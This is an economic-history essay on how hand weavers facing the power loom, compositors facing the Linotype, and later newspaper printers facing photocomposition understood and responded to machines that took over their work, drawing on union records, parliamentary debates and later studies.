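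The weavers had reached a conclusion similar to Ricardo's, but for a different reason. They complained that power looms undersold them, whereas Ricardo worried about employers diverting capital from wages into machines. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress and protests probably influenced him, though they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Barton had also put the argument to him four years earlier.

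Many weavers saw the threat from the power loom early. Hansard records that in 1811 a Commons committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley and rejected the idea of holding back labour-saving machinery. In 1812 a crowd burned down a power-loom factory at Westhoughton in Lancashire. Power looms were still rare, so weavers who blamed them for low pay at that date were mostly wrong about what the looms had done so far, though they were right about where the machine would lead.

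Ricardo never adopted their remedies. Even after changing his mind, he opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought capital would go abroad instead.

### Parliament, the courts and the employers

The weavers knew who made the decisions and tried almost every way of influencing them. When they petitioned for a minimum wage in 1808, they raised money in London for the campaign, and Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and MP, gave 30 guineas. Petitioners in 1837 supported their case with a survey of 876 Manchester families, who, according to Hansard, depended on the income from 1,740 looms.

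The weavers' most sophisticated attempt to have prices regulated was a lawsuit in Scotland, which Murray describes in detail. Parliament had rejected the petitions of 1808 and 1811, so early in 1812 the Scottish weavers' union asked the Glasgow magistrates to regulate prices. When the magistrates refused, the union followed the advice of two eminent Edinburgh advocates and took several manufacturers before the justices of the peace under old Scottish statutes on wages. The justices heard a very large number of witnesses and found the weavers' rates "moderate and reasonable." The Court of Session, Scotland's supreme civil court, confirmed that justices had the power to fix wages. But neither court ordered the manufacturers to pay those rates, and they went on paying less.

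The weavers then went on strike. They believed this was legal, because a senior judge had recently said that papermakers could strike in any numbers once the justices had approved their prices. By some accounts 40,000 looms stopped. The strikers ran short of money and gave up after about twelve weeks. The authorities charged fourteen committee members, and seven went to prison. During the trials, a bill to repeal the statutes the weavers had relied on was passing through Parliament. The weavers had understood the law well enough to win their case, but they were wrong to think that winning would make employers pay the approved prices, or that they could safely strike.

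Weavers had very little electoral power. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10 per cent of adult men could vote before 1832, and most working men still could not vote after the Reform Act of that year. Weavers therefore strongly supported parliamentary reform. In October 1816 a meeting in Paisley, one of the main weaving towns, blamed the distress on misguided government policies and petitioned for the right to elect representatives every year.

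Bowring's behaviour in 1835 gives a good idea of how much influence the weavers had by then. Many of his constituents in Kilmarnock were weavers. They had petitioned for wage boards, and the town council had expressed support. He spoke at length against the plan, then abstained out of respect for their wishes. The Commons refused to let Maxwell bring in his bill.

The weavers were also realistic about their employers. Most manufacturers owned yarn but no expensive machinery that a strike would leave idle, and they could send the yarn to Ireland or to villages without a union. The Scottish unions of the 1830s therefore wanted to organise every weaver in the country, and admitted that only a union covering the whole United Kingdom could stop the undercutting. They started a newspaper, the *Weavers' Journal*, to keep scattered members in touch. But about half of Scotland's weavers did not join.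 Some were too poor to pay or had lost interest. Others believed that supply and demand made unions futile, which was roughly what Bowring and Poulett Thomson believed about wage boards.

### What did the machine breakers object to?

Most of the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were not cotton weavers. But their letters and choice of targets show that workers could object to particular uses of a machine without objecting to machinery in general.

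Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties made stockings and lace on a hand-driven frame invented more than two centuries earlier. They objected to how some employers used the frame, not to the frame itself. In a declaration of January 1812, addressed from Ned Ludd's office in Sherwood Forest, they threatened to break frames that made certain kinds of shoddy goods, and frames whose owners paid less than the agreed price or paid in anything but money. They especially disliked "cut-ups," cheap stockings sewn together from wide pieces of knitting. When they broke into workshops, they often smashed the frames of masters who underpaid and spared the rest.

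The croppers of Yorkshire did object to new machines. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. Gig mills could do the raising, and shearing frames the cutting. Old laws restricted gig mills and required apprenticeships until Parliament repealed them in 1809. Before the repeal, woollen workers passed a resolution, reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, accusing their opponents of wanting the laws repealed so that they could "erect Factories at will." The workers saw that the dispute over the old laws was about who would control the trade.

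In 1812 the owner of some shearing frames near Huddersfield received a letter from someone who signed himself as Ned Ludd's clerk. The writer said the Luddites would not lay down their arms until the House of Commons put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality," meaning machinery that harmed ordinary people. He judged machines by their effects, much as the weavers did when they asked for a tax on power looms instead of a ban.

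We should not rely too heavily on these letters, because their anonymous writers wanted to frighten people and exaggerated their numbers. The choice of targets is better evidence, because Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and the men who chose which frames to smash were risking their lives. Cotton weavers were sometimes less selective. The rioters who attacked steam looms at Hutchesontown, in Glasgow, in 1823 probably included hand weavers, and Murray records that at least one person threw vitriol.

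### Did staying in the trade show a misunderstanding?

Many officials thought the weavers did not understand their own position. The royal commission that reported in 1841, whose members included the economist Nassau Senior, held that there were too many weavers and that no law could raise their wages while this was so. It said they should leave the trade and keep their children out of it. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes one commissioner, who wrote that the weaver's best friends were those who would help him "transfer his labour to other channels of industry."

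Officials tended to judge the weavers' understanding by whether they agreed with the political economy of the day. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom was pleased to find that weavers had "juster ideas" about machinery than it expected, by which it meant that they accepted that labour-saving inventions were good for a commercial country. In 1835 ministers called the weavers' hopes for wage regulation a delusion. Poulett Thomson said that weavers had admitted their mistake whenever he put the case to them fairly, but a poor man might have had other reasons to agree with a minister.

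It is harder to explain away the fact that the weavers kept putting their children to the loom. In 1837 a Glasgow newspaper called it "totally inexplicable" that there were still so many weavers when better machines were likely to push prices even lower. The MP Edward Baines complained that the weavers were creating more competition for themselves, and their union rules support his complaint. The Scottish association of 1824 limited each member to two apprentices because it knew there were too many weavers, but the limit did not include his own family.

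When someone in Kilmarnock asked weavers in 1837 why they put their children to work at the loom, they answered, "We cannot help ourselves," because other trades limited the number of apprentices. According to Hansard, an MP who spoke for the weavers told the Commons that "dire necessity" made parents do this when their children were between eight and ten. A child at the loom brought in a little money immediately.

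The weavers often took other work when they could get it, which we would not expect if they had misunderstood their prospects. Murray found that 1,305 children of Glasgow hand weavers were working in the city's spinning mills in 1837, though they were a small proportion of the weavers' children there. In Belfast in 1826, several hundred weavers broke stones for the roads at 10 pence a day. Scottish weavers took the jobs of striking calico printers in 1834 and striking miners in 1837, which made other trades more determined to keep them out. Many of the newcomers who took up weaving were poor immigrants for whom even a weaver's pay was better than nothing, so their entry into the trade is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems.

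Some weavers expected a recovery. W. E. Hickson, who worked on the inquiry, described old men who had stayed "in hope of better times" until they were too weak to do anything else. Earlier recoveries gave them some reason to hope. Murray reproduces the yearly earnings of James Smith, who wove fancy cloth in Paisley: nearly £60 in 1814, £40 in 1816, £58 in 1818, £41 in 1820 and £57 in 1822. A weaver who waited out the slumps of 1816 and 1820 would have been right to do so. But after the crash of 1825–26, Smith never again earned much more than £40 a year. It probably took years for anyone in his position to tell that this slump was different, and by then many weavers were too old or too poor to move.

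Plain weavers, at least in the 1830s, therefore seem to have stayed in the trade more for lack of alternatives than out of ignorance. For weavers in the early 1820s, who were younger and had more savings, misplaced hope may have mattered more.

### How much did they understand?

The weavers understood the power loom itself well. They knew the motions it copied, and people from their trade helped to make it work. They also had a good practical sense of which cloths it could not yet weave. Few of them seem to have foreseen how quickly it would overcome those limits, but the government's own experts in 1840 did not foresee this either.

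The weavers' understanding of the market was fair to good. Organised weavers recognised the undercutting, the excess of labour and the threat from machinery, and they saw before Ricardo did that machinery would reduce demand for their labour. They were less reliable on the timing and on how much of the damage the power loom had caused. Their proposals were more coherent than their critics allowed, but would probably have failed in export markets.

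**The weavers knew very well which institutions made the decisions, but had a poor understanding of how to influence them.** They could identify the right committee, statute or employer, and they sometimes won the argument. Knowing more about Parliament probably would not have got them a minimum wage.

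## Why did hand compositors keep their position when the Linotype arrived?

Most American compositors kept their trade when the Linotype arrived, and many were better off by 1904 than before. The machine set type at least four times as fast as a man working by hand, but printers got the jobs operating it, and cheaper typesetting led publishers to print much more. The losses came mostly in a few bad years in the mid-1890s and fell mainly on older men. The trade collapsed only decades later, with photocomposition.

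The hand compositors' case seems to support the view that understanding protects people, because their union studied the Linotype while it was still rare and then helped members learn to run it. The compositors also had other advantages, and people who knew the trade disagreed about what had saved them.

### Setting type by hand and by machine

A hand compositor worked from a case divided into boxes, one for each character. He picked out the letters one at a time, lined them up in a small tray called a stick, and adjusted the spaces until the line exactly filled the column. After printing, he had to return every letter to its box, a step printers called distribution. According to Barnett, typesetting in 1887 was essentially the same craft as in the sixteenth century.

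Inventors in France and England were promoting typesetting machines by the 1840s. Typically, pressing a key released a piece of ordinary type from a magazine, but someone still had to space each line and distribute the type afterwards. History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* quotes the printing historian Ellic Howe as saying that such machines could do three times the work of a fast hand compositor but did not pay unless youths or women did all the distribution cheaply. The London Society of Compositors never allowed that, so London printers rarely used the machines. Jarrige (2007), in *The Gender of the Machine*, cites a French jury that made a similar calculation in 1844. The jury thought a machine could save 4 or 5 of the 17.50 francs it cost to set 35,000 letters by hand, if women and children replaced the men.

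The Linotype did away with distribution by hand, because it cast new metal for every line. The Library of Congress's *The Linotype* describes most of the steps:

1. The operator pressed a key, and a small mould of that letter, called a matrix, dropped out of a magazine and joined the line.
2. Wedge-shaped spacers between the words spread the line to the full width of the column.
3. The machine pumped molten metal against the row of matrices and cast the whole line as one solid piece, or slug.
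4. It then carried the matrices back to the top, where a distinct pattern of notches made each one drop into its own place in the magazine.
5. After the printing, workers melted down the slugs.

A Linotype operator had to reset the whole line to correct a mistake. Experts put the machine's average output at 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour, compared with at most 1,000 by hand, though operators took some years to reach that speed. The machine was best at plain columns of text, or "straight matter". Printers still had to set fancy work by hand, read the proofs and make up the pages.

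### How much work did the Linotype take over?

The *New-York Tribune*, whose publisher had invested in the Linotype, began using it in 1886 and had 42 machines by 1889. The manufacturer built only 304 Linotypes between 1887 and 1891, but it built 1,076 in 1895 alone. By the end of 1903 the total was 8,618, of which about 7,500 were working in the United States and Canada.

Barnett used these figures to estimate how many hand compositors it would have taken to do the machines' work. Each machine did the work of four men, which gave 30,000. Many offices ran two or three shifts, with about three operators for every two machines, which raised the figure to 45,000. But operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors about ten, so he subtracted a fifth to get 36,000.

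Barnett called this the potential displacement. It does not subtract the jobs of the roughly 11,000 operators who were doing that work, so even if the amount of printing had stayed the same, the net loss would have been nearer 25,000 jobs. That would still have been a very large loss, since census figures he cites imply that the United States had only about 106,000 printers and compositors in 1900.

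The best evidence of actual losses is an 1895 report by the secretary of New York's printers' union on 15 of the city's offices. They had installed 293 Linotypes, and the number of printers they employed had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a drop of 36 per cent, or slightly less than two printers for each machine. The loss may have been larger, because the offices had also used 396 substitutes before the machines came, and Barnett gives no later figure for them.

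Between 300 and 400 of the remaining printers were running the machines, at an average of 3,445 ems an hour. If they worked eight hours a day, they did what roughly 800 to 1,100 hand compositors had done in a ten-hour day. We would expect the offices to have shed about 500 to 700 people, and they shed 544. This suggests that extra printing had not yet saved many jobs there. The offices lost fewer people than the machine's speed would suggest, mainly because printers rather than newcomers were operating it.

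### Cheaper typesetting led to more of it

Publishers used their savings from the Linotype to compete by making their newspapers bigger, which gave compositors more type to set. If publishers had instead cut prices and sold more copies, press operators would have gained but compositors would not, because a page needs setting only once, however many copies are printed.

Most newspaper offices that installed Linotypes also stopped using "plate matter" entirely. This was ready-made text that many papers had bought to fill space because setting their own was so expensive. Editors became more willing to throw away text after an operator had set it, and offices added capacity to set more in the last few hours before going to press.

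Book and commercial printers passed on much of the saving from typesetting machines to their customers, who ordered far more work. In 1896 a trade journal, the *American Bookmaker*, complained that employers were foolishly giving the public "advantages which should accrue to them." It guessed that fewer than one in ten firms with the machines were making more profit than before.

Barnett concluded that from 1897 the growth in printing more than made up for the labour the Linotype saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspaper offices which had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before, though this was an opinion rather than a count. The economy was also recovering from a depression, so the machine probably did not cause all of the growth.

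### What happened to pay and hours?

Barnett compared union pay scales in the ten largest American cities. Hand compositors had earned a set price per 1,000 ems, which he treated as an hour's wage on the assumption that they set 1,000 ems an hour. These are the rates for day work in five of the cities and the average for all ten:

| City | Hand compositor, 1891 (cents an hour) | Machine operator, 1904 (cents an hour) | Operator's weekly hours |
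|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 40 | 50.0 | 48 |
| Chicago | 41 | 50.0 | 48 |
| Philadelphia | 40 | 41.7 | 48 |
| Buffalo | 33 | 46.4 | 42 |
| San Francisco | 45 | 60.0 | 45 |
| Average of ten cities | 39.6 | 49.1 | – |

Hourly pay had risen by about a quarter. Dividing each city's weekly wage by its weekly hours gives an average of 49.1 cents for day work, as shown here, and 55.4 for night work. Barnett's figure of about 20 per cent seems to be wrong, and so does the rise of about 29 per cent implied by the averages printed in his table, which are 51 cents for day work and 57 for night work.

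An operator who earned 25 percent more per hour and worked eight hours instead of ten took home the same amount each day. But in Philadelphia, by the same reckoning, a day worker's pay fell from $4.00 a day to $3.33. However, the scales were minimum rates, and many operators earned more. The New York union told an arbitration hearing in 1903 that half the city's newspaper operators did.

The comparison may also overstate what hand compositors earned. Newspaper unions used to insist that publishers provide six or seven hours of typesetting a day, and compositors spent much of the rest of a ten-hour day returning used type to its cases. If they set 1,000 ems an hour only while setting type, they earned less than $3 a day in 1891, and the operators' gain was much larger. None of these figures is adjusted for changes in prices.

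The shorter day was the clearest benefit. By 1904 probably 80 to 90 per cent of union operators worked no more than 48 hours a week, and proofreaders and hand compositors in the same offices usually got the same hours. Publishers resisted little because a newspaper needs most of its typesetting just before it goes to press, so they preferred to have more men and machines working fewer hours, which they could now afford. But operators all agreed that running the machine at high speed was far more tiring than setting type by hand.

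### How did the union learn about the machine?

*neither boy nor man* (Pelletier, 2026) uses Canadian trade journals to show that few printers took typesetting machines seriously before the mid-1880s. In 1881, one journal reprinted an article predicting that a machine would set only plain text and that compositors would have to add anything fancy by hand. This described the later machines fairly well, but the article did not indicate how much of a newspaper was plain text.

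The International Typographical Union covered the United States and Canada. In 1888, when fewer than 100 Linotypes existed, its convention resolved to recognise typesetting machines and told local unions to get union men working on them at the same pay as hand compositors. In 1889 the union ordered that only trained printers should run the machines. Many members were reluctant to learn the machines, so the 1890 convention urged them to.

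The two men from Indianapolis strongly influenced this policy. Their report came out as a pamphlet and in the union's journal, and the convention of June 1891 adopted both their main ideas, pay by time and a shorter day. Pelletier records that a committee that year also wanted members to get a fair share of the savings. The committee argued that economical use of the machines depended on "highly skilled and intelligent labor," which the union could supply. In 1893 the convention repealed the rules on pay and hours because local unions wanted to decide for themselves, but nearly all of them kept negotiating for the same terms.

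Knowing about the machine was of little use to a compositor who could not operate it. Local unions therefore negotiated "learners' scales" with employers, which set temporarily lower pay while a man practised. Some larger unions bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Most local unions also persuaded employers to train their existing men, so that experts from other cities would not take the jobs.

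The union kept apprentices off the machines for the same reason. The apprentices learned faster than older men, but they could wait, while a compositor who had lost his place had to learn the machine or leave the trade. The union relaxed this rule in 1893, then tightened it the next year when many members were out of work. It did not allow employers to use text that apprentices had set on a machine until 1903, and then only in the last three months of their training.

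The union's president, William Prescott, also understood the market. Some members wanted to compete with the machine by accepting less for hand work. He told the 1894 convention that they would have to take cuts of 40 to 60 per cent, and that almost any unskilled job would give a man a better living than that. He added that low rates for hand work would lower machine operators' pay too.

Employers were not obviously better informed than the union. The J. B. McLean company, a Canadian publisher, tested a rival to the Linotype called the Rogers Typograph for several months in 1893 and printed the results in its trade journal. The machine lost the company $17.24 in the first month but later saved money. The company still gave it up because the work looked so poor.

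### Which compositors lost?

Older compositors who had spent their lives setting straight matter lost the most. They could not work the machine fast enough, and they were too specialised to move into other branches of the trade. Some went to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left printing.

The later growth in printing did little for the compositors who had lost their jobs. Younger men moved from other kinds of printing work into the machine jobs, and Barnett found that newcomers to the trade filled most of the places those men left. The number of skilled jobs could therefore recover even though many of the people who had lost one never returned to the trade.

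The damage was more widespread between 1894 and 1896, when a business depression coincided with the fastest spread of the machines and many printers could not find work. The depression alone had already done much harm. In October 1893 a fifth of the members of the separate German-language printers' union had no job. Unions in several cities limited members to five days' work a week so that others could fill in. Some compositors formed partnerships and set type for publishers at prices below their own union's rates. Others started small newspapers, and some of them made a living with help from sympathetic neighbours.

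In Melbourne the first cuts were much deeper than in New York. The city's Old Treasury Building museum reports that *The Age* cut its staff from 120 to 44 and the *Argus* cut its staff to 20. The machines arrived during a depression, when publishers were anxious to save money. Yet compositors' unions in Australia kept tight control of the Linotype and reserved it for men who had served an apprenticeship. Operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week in 1926, when the basic wage for men was £4 4s. Union control decided who got the new jobs and probably helped keep pay high, but it could not stop a newspaper from employing far fewer people.

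London's compositors seem to have fared more like the Americans. In *The Compositor in London*, Cannon recalls from his research and years in the trade that machine operators were generally former hand compositors, and that the occupation was still flourishing in 1961. But the London Society of Compositors paid its unemployed members about £61,000 between 1893 and 1897, up from £39,000 in the previous five years, while its membership grew by only a tenth. Claims had already been rising fast before the society agreed its first pay scale for the Linotype in 1894, so we can't tell how much of the increase the machine caused.

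### Did skill or union power save the compositors?

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union. He told a federal commission that the machine "did not involve a wholesale disaster even for a time" because employers had to reckon with organised printers, though the loss of 36 per cent of printers in the New York offices suggests that he understated the early harm. D. F. Kennedy, one of the federation's organisers, said that without the union typists would have been running the machines. The economist John Commons argued in 1906 that the union had stopped employers from using the Linotype to train girls in three months instead of boys in three years.

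Barnett thought employers chose hand compositors to run the Linotype mainly because they did the work better, and only partly because of union pressure. He accepted that the union's hold on the big newspapers helped the compositors, and that some publishers gave in because they feared a boycott. But employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up because the results were poor. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, almost always chose printers too. The union's share of male operators also rose, from 92 per cent in 1901 to about 94 per cent in 1904. Barnett would have expected it to fall if the union had been forcing employers to hire the wrong people.

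His explanation was that a compositor could use nearly everything he knew on the new machine, except where each letter lay in the case. The Linotype's output also depended on its operator's skill, but the machine cost about the same to own and run whether he was fast or slow. If those costs came to $2 a day, a printer who earned $4 a day and set 32,000 ems would produce type at about 19 cents per 1,000 ems. A beginner who set half as much for half the pay would produce it at 25 cents, because the machine's daily cost would be spread over half as many ems.

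Barnett's evidence about women is less convincing. He pointed out that women were about 15 per cent of all printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 per cent of machine operators in 1904, and took this as a sign that employers did not want to replace men with women. But women had trouble getting the necessary training. Gotham Center's *Working Against Type* describes Ada Wolff, a Linotype operator at the *New York Times*, who had worked in printing since she was eleven. The union did not allow girls to become apprentices.

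We can partly separate the two explanations with the union's 1901 count of operators, which *Defending the Art Preservative* reproduces. Women made up 2.5 per cent of union operators but 15 per cent of non-union operators. The figures are not exact, because the local union officials who collected them missed some non-union workers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the union was keeping women out, as Commons believed. But 85 per cent of non-union operators were men, so employers outside the union's reach had not handed the machines over to women either.

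Employers in Toronto tried to replace union compositors. In October 1892 the *News* locked out its compositors and hired non-union operators, several of them women. Under the settlement, union men learned the machine for six weeks at $12 a week, and those who could set 2,000 ems an hour then took over the jobs at $14. Two firms that supplied ready-made text to newspapers also brought in women at lower pay, and the union won both disputes. It lost a fourth dispute, at a religious weekly, where women and boys replaced the strikers.

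These employers evidently thought that cheaper operators were worth hiring, and the union stopped most of them before anyone could find out whether they were right. The *News* was also using the Rogers Typograph, so its experience may be weak evidence about the Linotype. The union's victories hurt some of its own members. In 1895 it expelled Margaret Aitken for working through one of the strikes, though she had explained that, as a woman, she could not get another job as easily as a man.

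Employers elsewhere also disagreed about how hard the machine was to learn. *The Linotype* (*Press*, 1900) reports that a spokesman for New Zealand employers said anyone could learn it, including boys straight from school, and accused the union of shutting women out. He was arguing a case before a conciliation board, so he had reason to make the work sound easy. Hansard's *Linotype Operators* records a question from Sir W. Essex, an MP, during the First World War, when the army was taking operators. He said that few women could be found for such skilled and delicate work, and that the unions ordered out those whom employers did find.

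Both explanations are probably right about different things. Skill explains why employers were usually willing to hire printers at a printer's wage, even in non-union offices. Union power helps explain who got to learn that skill on the machine. It probably kept many women out, and it let men who had lost their jobs learn before the apprentices did.

The union's understanding of the machine was useful mainly because it led to training, which prepared members for the new jobs. The union seems to have been less sure why employers wanted its members. The 1891 committee had said that the machines needed skilled printers, but the union kept apprentices off them for another twelve years, partly because it feared that cheaper workers would take over. Barnett thought the union would have had no reason for this rule if it had really believed that only a trained printer could run a Linotype profitably.

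## Why did the same trade lose to photocomposition and computers?

Newspapers stopped needing typesetters once journalists could set their own words. For much of the twentieth century, a reporter typed a story and a Linotype operator typed it again to cast it in metal. By about 1980, a computer could store what the reporter had typed and send it to a machine that produced finished columns, so nobody had to retype it. American printers had seen this coming for at least ten years, and they learned to use the new equipment much as an earlier generation had learned the Linotype. New York's newspaper printers agreed to the change in exchange for lifetime jobs, but nobody replaced them when they left. In London, the owner of *The Times* dismissed thousands of strikers and published without them.

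### How newspapers did away with the second typing

Teletypesetting, which spread after the Second World War, split the Linotype operator's work in two. *Brothers* (1983), the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn's study of London compositors, describes the process (Whiki's *Cockburn 1983* excerpts it at length). An operator at a keyboard, usually one with a typewriter's layout, punched holes in a paper tape, and the tape then drove a casting machine in the next room or even another town. Several keyboards could keep one caster busy. The operator still decided where each line ended and which words to hyphenate, which took some of a compositor's judgement. But the tape did not have to come from the newspaper's own printers. A news agency could send the same tape to many papers, so each had one story fewer to set.

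In the 1960s, computers took over the job of calculating where each line should end to fit the column, so anyone who could type could now prepare the tape. Printing firms around the world soon had about 200 computers in use or on order, according to the National Academies' *Computerized Publishing*, although the first attempt to set a newspaper by computer had failed only three years earlier.

Photocomposition then got rid of the metal. The tape drove a machine that flashed light through a film negative of the alphabet and produced black letters on photographic paper. Printers cut up the paper and pasted it onto a page. They called the new methods "cold type" because nobody had to melt lead.

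The last step was direct input, in which journalists wrote and corrected their stories at computer terminals and the system sent the text on for typesetting. When the anthropologist Eve Hochwald interviewed New York newspaper printers in 1980–82, the former Linotype operators were typing advertisements but no longer any news (*Cold Type*, 1988). Others still pasted up pages, which took a good eye and some judgement. But they expected to lose that work too, because editors would soon be able to arrange whole pages on a screen.

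### What did the printers know?

The International Typographical Union took the new methods seriously. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *International Typographical Union* records that it moved its headquarters to Colorado Springs in 1961–62. The union ran a training centre that taught members photocomposition and other new processes. The Online Archive of California's guide to its archives, *International Typographical Union Records*, describes the union as committed to technological change and to keeping members' skills up to date.

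The American government also recommended this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) argued that if unions, companies and officials understood new technology in advance, they could plan retraining and limit the disruption to workers. It listed printing among the industries already using computers.

The best-informed printer was probably Bertram Powers, president of the union's New York local. Hochwald quotes him as saying in 1963, "We must of course accept the inevitability of automation," though a presenter on WNYC Studios' *Great Newspaper Strike 1962-1963* calls him "maybe the ultimate Luddite", someone who thought he could stop industrial progress. According to an account that History of Information reprints, he disguised himself as an apprentice in September 1973 and went to a trade show to see the latest photocomposing equipment.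 When he asked a salesman whether it was worthwhile, the salesman said it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant.

In New York, every printer with a guaranteed job learned the new processes. Printers at the *Times* took an eight-week course and told Hochwald scornfully that "typists" had taught it. The union insisted that everyone learn all the equipment, including machines only a few would ever run, so that managers could not later claim to need outside specialists.

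Knowing the equipment helped some workers win promotion, but a composing room needs only a few foremen. One general foreman credited his first promotion to knowing photocomposition, which his newspaper had begun using in the mid-1950s. He thought his part in the early work on cold type had won him the top job in 1968.

The printers did not understand computers as well as they had understood the Linotype. Cockburn observed that men who were used to cars and Linotypes felt "helpless before computer technology" and would not touch the circuits when something went wrong. They could operate the machine but had to wait for a technician to fix it. The New York machinists had an easier time, because they moved from maintaining Linotypes to maintaining terminals and computer printers.

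The printers probably understood the market better than their predecessors had in the 1890s, when the union was unsure why employers wanted its members. By 1974 the New York local was asking for guaranteed jobs, which suggests it did not expect the new machines to require printers.

### New York, from the strike to the 1974 agreement

In December 1962 the New York local, known as Big Six, began a 114-day strike. It closed the city's daily newspapers, one of them permanently by Hochwald's account. The publishers wanted unlimited use of tape from news agencies and an end to the printers' right to "bogus" work, which meant setting again any advertisement that had arrived ready-made.

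Accounts of the 1963 settlement disagree. The journalist Scott Sherman told WNYC Studios that the union got a pay rise but let publishers bring computerised typesetting into the composing room, so that its members "won the strike, but they lost the war." Hochwald thinks the settlement favoured the printers. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* cites a 1974 *New York Times* article for the claim that the publishers bargained away their right to new automation in 1965. The publishers got little use from whatever they won in 1963. The *Times* had hoped to start moving to computers in 1964 but did not manage it. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half of the savings in wages, according to Time's *Unions*. The owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay while the paper was short of money, and gave up the computer.

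For about ten years the printers could keep computers out, or at least charge a great deal for letting them in. But this did nothing to make the newspapers profitable. New York had eight English-language dailies in 1960 and four in 1970. The publishers blamed labour disputes as much as the loss of advertising, though they had an obvious interest in blaming the disputes.

The printers' power to stop a newspaper ended in May 1974. History of Information reports that when Big Six struck the *Daily News*, the paper could print two million copies a day without them. A photograph from that week, in NYU Special Collections' *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out*, has a caption blaming management for the stoppage. Publishers had long wanted to be able to print without the printers. More than twenty years earlier, Time's *The Press* had described a trial edition that the *Times* produced without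 them. The *Times* had hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at a cost of about $20,000 a week.

Two months after the *Daily News* dispute, on 29 July 1974, the union and the publishers reached an agreement. Under its main terms, as Hochwald gives them, the publishers could automate the composing room as much as they liked, but every printer they then employed had a job for life. The workforce could shrink only as men retired, died or chose to leave. Pay would rise by 3 per cent a year, plus a cost-of-living allowance. The contract ran for eleven years from 1973, and the two sides later extended it.

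The members approved the agreement by 1,009 to 41. Hochwald says that it protected about 2,500 men, while History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* gives the more exact figure of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, of whom 810 worked at the *Times*. The *Times* set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978.

It is not obvious why the publishers conceded so much to a union that could no longer stop the *Daily News*. One reason is probably that they still needed its agreement to automate without a long fight, which might have brought in the other newspaper unions. The guarantee was also less expensive than it sounds, because its annual cost fell as printers left. The savings from automation were large. Estimates that Hochwald collected suggest one person using cold type could set four to ten times as much as a Linotype operator.

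The printers' leverage in 1974 therefore came mostly from their old contracts and the trouble they could still cause, and no longer from their skill. They could trade their consent to automation only once, and Hochwald concludes that the union had in effect "negotiated its own demise."

### Secure, well paid and idle

The guarantee protected the printers' incomes well. In 1974 they earned between $292 and $319 for a 34.5-hour week, depending on the shift. By 1980–81 their base pay was $565, while other newspaper crafts got $430 to $480. US consumer prices rose by about 84 per cent between 1974 and 1981, so the printers roughly kept up with inflation when many American workers did not. By 1982 the average printer earned about $30,000 a year.

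Few of the printers wanted to leave. The contract offered a bonus of $2,500 to $4,000 for early retirement, about 8 to 13 weeks' pay. Hochwald notes that money was not the only reason they stayed, citing *Printers face automation* (1980), in which the sociologists Theresa Rogers and Nathalie Friedman compared those who retired early with those who kept working. Publishers elsewhere later had to offer far more. After the Detroit newspaper strike of the 1990s, the CWA, which the typographers' union had by then joined, announced a voluntary payment of $70,000 for about 90 workers there with lifetime guarantees.

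The newspapers had stopped taking apprentices in the 1960s, so the workforce grew old. The 35 printers Hochwald interviewed had an average age of 62, and 18 of them were already eligible to retire. Her sample leaves out everyone who had taken the bonus, many of them younger men, so it may exaggerate how old and anxious the workforce had become.

The men who stayed did not have enough to do. They were sensitive about their idleness because they were afraid of losing the guarantee. One was still angry, three years later, that a researcher had quoted his joke about sunbathing on the roof. The composing room had become cool, clean and quiet, but one of them pointed out that the air conditioning was for the machines. Seniority, which had once brought a man better assignments, now brought him little more than first choice of shifts and holidays. One printer came back from sick leave to find another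 man in his usual place at the paste-up boards, and their colleagues had to separate them.

Hochwald's findings fit a broader study of American printing from 1931 to 1978, *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982). They found that skill levels in the industry had fallen, largely because firms had adopted more mechanized techniques. They thought that shrinking profits after the war had pushed large printing firms to do so. Figures for a single industry over time cannot fully separate the effect of machinery from that of other changes in those decades, but they do show that New York was not unusual in losing its craft skills, although what its printers got in return was more unusual.

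The new jobs were mostly outside the printers' jurisdiction, the union's recognised right to have its own members do a particular kind of work. Some were covered by the Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and clerical staff, and many others had no union. A merger with the Guild might have given the printers some influence over those jobs. The two unions began discussing a merger in 1976, but the printers' executive board rejected it in 1981. Hochwald attributes the rejection to the printers seeing themselves as members of a skilled craft. If she is right, the printers understood the machine and its effect on their jobs but misjudged which allies they would need. In December 1986, after 134 years as a separate organisation, the union merged with the Communications Workers of America instead.

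### A typist's keyboard

For many men, retraining felt like a demotion. The Linotype had 90 keys in an arrangement quite unlike a typewriter's, and an operator's speed depended on knowing it. The new terminals generally had typewriter keyboards, which Cockburn points out was a choice. The manufacturer Linotype-Paul built a board with the old layout, and each operator could have been allowed to pick his own layout at the start of a shift. But most manufacturers and employers seemed to agree that getting rid of the Linotype layout was "economically and politically important." The typewriter layout forced experienced operators to compete in a skill that many typists already had.

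Most typists were women, and the compositors' unions had spent decades keeping women out of their trade. In 1907 the secretary of the London Society of Compositors told an official committee that typesetting was men's work because people had always seen it that way. When a committee member pressed him, he admitted that nothing about the work was unsuitable for women.

Seventy years later, his successors sat at small plastic keyboards and felt that they were doing "a woman's job". The paper and glue they used to make up pages reminded Cockburn of a kindergarten. She thought much of their bitterness came from having to accept either that typing was unskilled and they had lost their skill entirely, or that it was skilled and many women were as skilled as they were.

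The unions' long exclusion of women, which had helped reserve the Linotype for union men in the 1890s, may also have weakened them by the 1970s. It meant that publishers could hire from a large pool of competent typists who had never belonged to a printers' union and had little reason to be loyal to one.

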